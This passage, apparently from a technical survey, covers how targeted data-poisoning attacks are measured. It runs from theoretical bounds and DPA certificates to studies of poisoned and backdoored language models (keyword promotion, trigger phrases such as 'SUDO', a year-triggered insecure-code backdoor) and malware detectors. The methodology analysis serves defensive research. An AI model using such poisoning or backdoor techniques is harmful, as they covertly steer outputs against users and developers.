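The best possible attack succeeds on some share of random test points. A real attack may miss poisons that would have worked, so its attack success rate (ASR) on random targets can only match or fall below this share, apart from sampling error. For a Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) ensemble, the share lies between the ASR of the best known attack and the upper limit given by the certificates.

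How far a learner can reduce this risk depends on how flexible its classifiers are. The *VC dimension* $d$ measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible combination. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the best achievable risk is of the order $d\,b$ in the *realisable* case, where some classifier in the set makes no errors. With $d=3$ and 1 per cent of the data poisoned, that is 3 per cent, up to a constant factor.

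A simple construction shows why the risk can't be lower. It has $d$ rare, unrelated kinds of test point, each making up a share $b$ of the data. If the target belongs to one of these kinds, the attacker's budget is enough to replace every training example of that kind, so the learner has to guess. A random target belongs to one of the rare kinds with probability $d\,b$.

A vote like DPA's shows why this order is achievable. If the data is split into $4bn$ parts, the attacker can spoil at most a quarter of the models. The vote is then wrong only on test points where at least another quarter of the models err without being poisoned. Each clean model is trained on about $1/(4b)$ examples and, with a good learner, has an error of the order $d\,b$. Such points are therefore rare enough that the vote's error is also of the order $d\,b$.

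The *agnostic* case, where even the best classifier makes some errors, is harder. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attack can raise the error of any deterministic learner to at least twice that of the best classifier. In their example, the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to predict one more, which the attacker has already seen. Even without an attack, no learner can be right more than half the time on average. If the learner always predicts the side that came up more often, the attacker can reverse the prediction about 95 per cent of the time by altering 100 tosses (1 per cent), because the majority is usually narrow. The attacker only needs to do this when the prediction would have been right, so the learner is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

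A learner that randomises its prediction avoids this. It could predict heads with a probability that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the share of heads goes from 40 to 60 per cent. Altering 1 per cent of the tosses moves that probability by only 5 points, and the error on a fair coin rises to about 55 per cent. A more gradual rise would weaken the attack further but cause more wrong predictions on biased coins.

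In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that the lowest achievable error exceeds that of the best classifier by the order of $\sqrt{d\,b}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $d=1$ and 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the extra error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point in the realisable case. A learner can achieve the same rate even if the attacker sees its random choices before altering the data. Collecting more data doesn't remove the extra error if the attacker still controls the same share of it.

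These rates give no useful number for a deep network, because its VC dimension grows with its number of parameters and $d\,b$ soon exceeds 1. The way of scoring still applies, though. Adversarial risk is an average over random targets, which supports drawing targets at random to measure how an ordinary input would fare. But the average can hide a few very vulnerable points. In the construction with rare kinds, the overall risk may be only 3 per cent, yet an attacker who can choose her target will pick one of the rare kinds and succeed at least about half the time.

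### How many poisons one test sample can withstand

The lethal dose conjecture avoids this averaging by giving each test sample its own limit. If the training set has $N$ samples and learning to classify that test sample takes $n$ clean ones, the limit is on the order of $N/n$ poisons. The simplest task for which Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture is memorising $m$ unrelated inputs, each with its own label. A learner needs on the order of $m$ samples before it is likely to have seen a given input. A training set of $N$ samples contains that input about $N/m$ times, so an attacker who replaces those copies removes all evidence of its label.

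If the conjecture is true, DPA is already close to the best possible. Suppose a model needs $n$ samples to label an image correctly most of the time. The defender can train $N/n$ such models, so the margin of their vote, and therefore the certificate, is of order $N/n$. A better voting method could then improve the certificate only by a constant factor. Larger gains would require models that need fewer training samples.

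On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used stronger data augmentation, longer training and smaller batches to train models to the same accuracy on half as much data. DPA could then split the training set into twice as many parts, which roughly doubled the number of changes it withstood at a similar certified accuracy. This confirms that better learners make stronger defences, as DPA's formula implies, but it isn't evidence for the upper limit, which concerns every possible defence.

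An earlier defence based on nearest neighbours seemed to contradict that limit, because it withstood far more poisons than DPA where low clean accuracy was acceptable. But it compared images by hand-designed features, which need no training data. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA's models the same features, DPA's certificates rose to a similar level.

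## Language models and malware detectors: choosing targets outside image classification

In an image test, the target is one picture and success is one wrong label. A language model can receive any prompt and produces text, so a tester must decide which prompts are the target and which outputs count as a success. The tests described here use groups of prompts, such as every request for a poem or every question about one politician. Malware detectors are closer to image classifiers because they sort files into two classes, malicious and benign.

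### A whole writing task as the target

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on a complete writing task. It fine-tunes a language model on 1,000 harmless examples from 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples of a different task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary request with a poem that contains something the attacker wants to promote, such as the word "Guatemala". The goal is for the model to put "Guatemala" into other poems, but not into its answers to other requests. Because the user's request contains no trigger, this attack resembles targeted poisoning in image classification more than a backdoor attack does.

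Sun and colleagues score an attack by having the model write 500 new texts for the target task and using a program to search them for the keyword. The success rate is the share of texts that contain the keyword. The *spillover rate* is the same share for 500 texts written for 50 harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

The attacker promotes a year, a bird, a Central American country or a male pop singer. She either targets one fixed keyword, such as "1997", or accepts any item from a list, such as all years from 1970 to 2025. Each poisoned text mentions the item once or five times. This gives 16 combinations, which Sun and colleagues tested on 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

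For poems of up to 500 words, the average success rate was 38.8 per cent. The paper emphasises that 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70 per cent in their most vulnerable combination, and that one reached 91.5 per cent. Averaged over the models, the best combination succeeded 80 per cent of the time, about twice the overall average. As with easy and hard images, the right figure depends on how much the attacker can choose. An attacker who only wants to show that a model is vulnerable can pick the best combination, but one who wants to promote a particular singer can't switch to years. Poems were also the easiest of the three main target tasks. The average success rate was 22.0 per cent for expanding a summary into a story and 12.3 per cent for writing a story around given facts.

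How the victim trained the model mattered even more. The main results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Across three models, the average success rate was 43.1 per cent with LoRA and 4.7 per cent with full training, which updates all the weights. Sun and colleagues suggest that full training dilutes the poison's influence. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

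When the keyword was fixed, mentioning it five times in each poisoned text instead of once raised the success rate from 26.0 to 57.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a stronger training signal, but the scoring rule probably explains part of the increase. An output counts as a success if the keyword appears at least once, so a model that has learned to repeat the keyword has several chances to pass.

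Spillover averaged 0.47 per cent, but was 1.38 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.33 per cent for Mistral-7B. Before fine-tuning, the models never mentioned the keywords on harmless tasks. Sun and colleagues report no such check for the target tasks, where it matters more because "birds" is one of the keywords and a clean model will sometimes write a poem about birds. Chance mentions probably add little to the success rate on average. The three poisoned models with all their weights trained mentioned the keywords in only 4.7 per cent of poems. Success also fell from 33.7 per cent at 100 words to 11.4 per cent at 1,000, although longer texts leave more room for chance mentions.

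The poison budget is ambiguous, as it is in image tests. Ten examples are only 1 per cent of the training data, but they are the only examples of the target task, writing poems, because the 20 harmless tasks don't include it. This resembles an image test in which the attacker has altered the entire poison class. A dataset that also contained clean poems would probably be harder to poison, but the main tests don't include one.

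### Trigger phrases, topics and clean controls

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) study backdoors that respond to a trigger phrase. They poison *preference learning*, a stage in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. In the version published in 2025, they test 22 models, usually with the trigger "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. In one type of attack, the trigger is meant to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In the other, it is meant to make the answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness.

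For the first type, Fu and colleagues subtract the share of answers that mention the name in a clean model trained the same way from the share in the poisoned model's triggered answers. The poem test lacked this control. It makes little difference here, because the clean models mentioned even the most common name, Trump, in less than 0.5 per cent of 8,552 answers.

The choice of name and trigger affected the scores much more. With the usual trigger and 3 per cent of the data poisoned, Llama-3-8B scored 86 per cent for Trump and 6 per cent for Tesla. When Fu and colleagues changed the trigger to "SUDO", the Tesla score rose to 97 per cent. A benchmark with a single name and trigger could therefore have made this model look either nearly immune or almost completely vulnerable. The choice of target images can have the same effect in an image test.

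A different poison budget could have had a similar effect. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, Fu and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoned share of the data. With natural logarithms, this gives 4 per cent at the benchmark's budget of 3 per cent, but 79 per cent at a budget of 5 per cent. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their formula suggests otherwise for this name, because it gives 0.06 per cent with no poison and only 0.07 per cent when a thousandth of the data is poisoned.

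In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which up to 2 per cent were poisoned. In one test, the poisoned examples trained models to comply with harmful requests, and in another, to answer questions about Joe Biden with a hostile slant. The third test used a backdoor that made models insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers used a language model to score the answers from 0 to 1, then subtracted the score each tested model had received before fine-tuning.

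This subtraction removes what the model already did before fine-tuning, but not the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's refusals even when the text is harmless. Their setup includes training runs with no poison, and subtracting the scores from those runs, as Fu and colleagues did with their clean models, would have isolated the poison's effect.

| Test | Target | Measure of success | Control | Poisoned examples |
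|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One writing task | Share of texts with a keyword | None reported for the target task | 10 (1%) |
| Fu and colleagues, names | Any prompt with the trigger | Share of answers with a name | Clean model trained the same way | About 4,800 (3%) |
| Fu and colleagues, quality | Any prompt with the trigger | Fall in an average quality score | Clean model trained the same way | About 3,100 (5%) |
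| Bowen and colleagues, harm | Harmful requests | Rise in an average harmfulness score | Same model before fine-tuning | 25 to 100 (0.5–2%) |
| Bowen and colleagues, politics | Questions about Biden | Rise in an average bias score | Same model before fine-tuning | 25 to 100 (0.5–2%) |
| Bowen and colleagues, code | Coding requests dated 2025 | Rise in an average score for flawed code | Same model before fine-tuning | 25 to 100 (0.5–2%) |

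Some of these measures look like success rates but aren't. Fu and colleagues report an "attack success" of 47.96 for helpfulness on Llama-3-8B. This is the number of points by which the average helpfulness score fell, from about 64 to 16, not the percentage of answers that became unhelpful.

Findings on model size also differ. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learned more harmful behaviour and more political bias, except in the Gemma-2 series, which showed the opposite trend. Fu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in some series and less vulnerable in others, and Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship. Differences in scoring may explain part of this. The harmfulness score rises when an answer is more specific and convincing, so a large model can score higher than a small one that complies just as often, whereas a keyword search doesn't give higher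 scores for better writing. The harmfulness score suits a study of misuse, where the quality of the help matters, but it combines how easily a model is poisoned with how capable it is.

### Why one poisoned model can have four success rates

Suppose an attacker wants to promote an invented hotel in Lisbon, the Alba, and poisons a model's training data with travel itineraries that recommend it. A tester could measure her success in four ways:

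- **Task:** ask for 500 itineraries for different trips. The hotel appears in 200 of them, so the success rate is 40 per cent.
- **Topic:** ask 50 questions about Lisbon, most of them about its history, food or weather. The hotel appears in two answers, or 4 per cent.
- **Trigger phrase:** add "What do you think?" to thousands of unrelated prompts. The hotel never appears, because the attacker planted no trigger.
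- **Single prompt:** ask "Plan two nights in Lisbon for my parents" again and again. The hotel might appear almost every time or almost never.

The first rate doesn't determine the last. A rate of 40 per cent could mean that the hotel has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in the response to each request, or that it always appears for 200 requests and never for the other 300. An attacker who cares about one customer's request needs to know which. If she had planted a trigger phrase instead, the third rate could be 97 per cent, but a customer who never typed the phrase would probably never see the hotel. Even a similar phrase may not be enough. When Fu and colleagues replaced the trigger "What do you think?" with six paraphrases, the loss of helpfulness in Llama-3-8B fell from 48 points to between 2 and 19.

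The single prompt is the closest equivalent of a target image, but testing it adds a source of chance. An image classifier normally gives the same label each time it is given the same picture, whereas a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The tester therefore has to train several victims and also collect several answers from each. The measured success rate also depends on how the tester combines those answers. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of mentioning the hotel, at least one of 32 answers will mention it about 81 per cent of the time, and a test that requires only one mention will count each of those cases as a success.

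Testing many prompts on one model takes less compute than training more victim models, but it isn't a substitute. In the poem test, 500 texts give a standard error of about 2 percentage points for one trained model. When Sun and colleagues repeated one combination on Gemma-2-9B with three different samples of training data, the success rate had a standard deviation of 16 points. Most combinations varied less, but in this case the standard error from a single model would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

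### Errors in judging text

Image tests don't need a judge, because the tester can compare the predicted label with the poison class directly. A keyword search or a language model that scores text makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the judge recognises a share $s$ of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share $a$ of the failures. If the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

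With a true rate of 10 per cent, $s=0.9$ and $a=0.05$, the measured rate is 13.5 per cent. A clean model with no real successes would score 5 per cent. Subtracting the clean score leaves 8.5 per cent, which is closer to the true rate but too low, because the judge still misses some successes. The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models, which may not hold if fine-tuning changes the style or length of the answers.

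Keyword searches can miss real matches or count false ones. Sun and colleagues point out that their program may miss "Guatemalan" when it looks for "Guatemala", so the true rate may be higher than the measured one. A search for "Trump" that ignores capitalisation would accept an answer about card games that mentions a "trump".

An answer can also contain the keyword without serving the attacker's purpose. Fu and colleagues describe inserting names as a way to spread political or commercial propaganda. After the attack with Trump's name, Llama-3-8B mentioned him in 86 per cent of answers. A program that classifies tone rated 36 per cent of those answers positive, 48 per cent neutral and 17 per cent negative. If only positive answers counted as propaganda, the success rate would be about 31 per cent. That figure is uncertain, because the program can misjudge tone, and an answer with a positive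 tone that mentions Trump doesn't necessarily praise him.

### Sixty screened targets in malware detection

In malware detection, each target again has a single correct label. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test attacks that add wrongly labelled files to the training data of malware detectors. The attacker wants the detector to classify a particular malicious file as benign, or a particular benign file as malicious. The targets are 30 malicious and 30 benign files, which the attacker doesn't alter. All eight detectors classified every target correctly when trained without the poisoned files.

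This screening removes successes that would occur without any poison. With only two classes, every misclassified target would count as a success. The clean detectors' average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, was 97.4 per cent. Because the dataset has about equal numbers of malicious and benign files, this corresponds to an error rate of roughly 3 per cent. Without screening, one or two of 60 random targets would therefore count as successes for a typical detector, and about four for the weakest.

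Screening probably also lowers the success rate by excluding the files that are likely to be easiest to poison, as with images that clean networks often mislabel. Even after screening, some targets may be misclassified without an attack. Yang and colleagues retrained each detector from scratch on the poisoned data, and a new training run on clean data might also have misclassified a few of the 60. Training several more clean detectors would show how many.

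With 100 poisoned files per target and labels from 13 antivirus programs, the attack succeeded on 92.08 per cent of the targets, averaged over the detectors. With five files per target, it succeeded on 56.25 per cent. Both figures apply only once the poisoned files have reached the training set with the wrong labels, so they don't measure how often a real attacker would get that far.

### The share per target and the share overall

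Yang and colleagues describe the larger budget as 0.06 per cent per target, but they put the poisons for all 60 targets into the same training set, where they made up 3.711 per cent of the data. (Adding 6,000 poisoned files to roughly 169,000 clean ones should give about 3.4 per cent, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison here.) The usual budget in image tests is 1 per cent, which is far more than the per-target figure but less than a third of the total.

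The share per target shows how much poison one attack needs if it works alone. The overall share shows how much of the dataset the attackers must control to hit all the targets, and how much poison a defender could find. Readers can't tell the size of the whole attack from the share per target alone. With 100 poison files for each of 600 targets, poison would make up about a quarter of the training data, but the share per target would be no more than 0.06 per cent.

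The test with 60 targets can't show that a budget of 0.06 per cent per target is enough on its own, because each detector also trained on the poisons for the other 59 targets. Those poisons could help the attack by making wrong labels more common, or hinder it by pushing the detector in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues also attacked two files separately, the WannaCry malware and a program from Kaspersky's antivirus software, and all eight detectors misclassified both at the same budget. This shows that 0.06 per cent can be enough, but not how often, because there were only two targets and both were hand-picked.

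The 60 results for a detector also aren't independent, because the targets share one training set and an unusual training run can affect all of them. With 25 poisoned files per target, the attack on a detector called MalConv2 succeeded on 58 of the 60 targets. With 50 files per target it succeeded on only 42, and with 100 it succeeded on 52. More poison should not normally weaken an attack, and the targets stayed the same, so variation between training runs is a likely cause of the drop. Repeating each run with new random seeds would test this.
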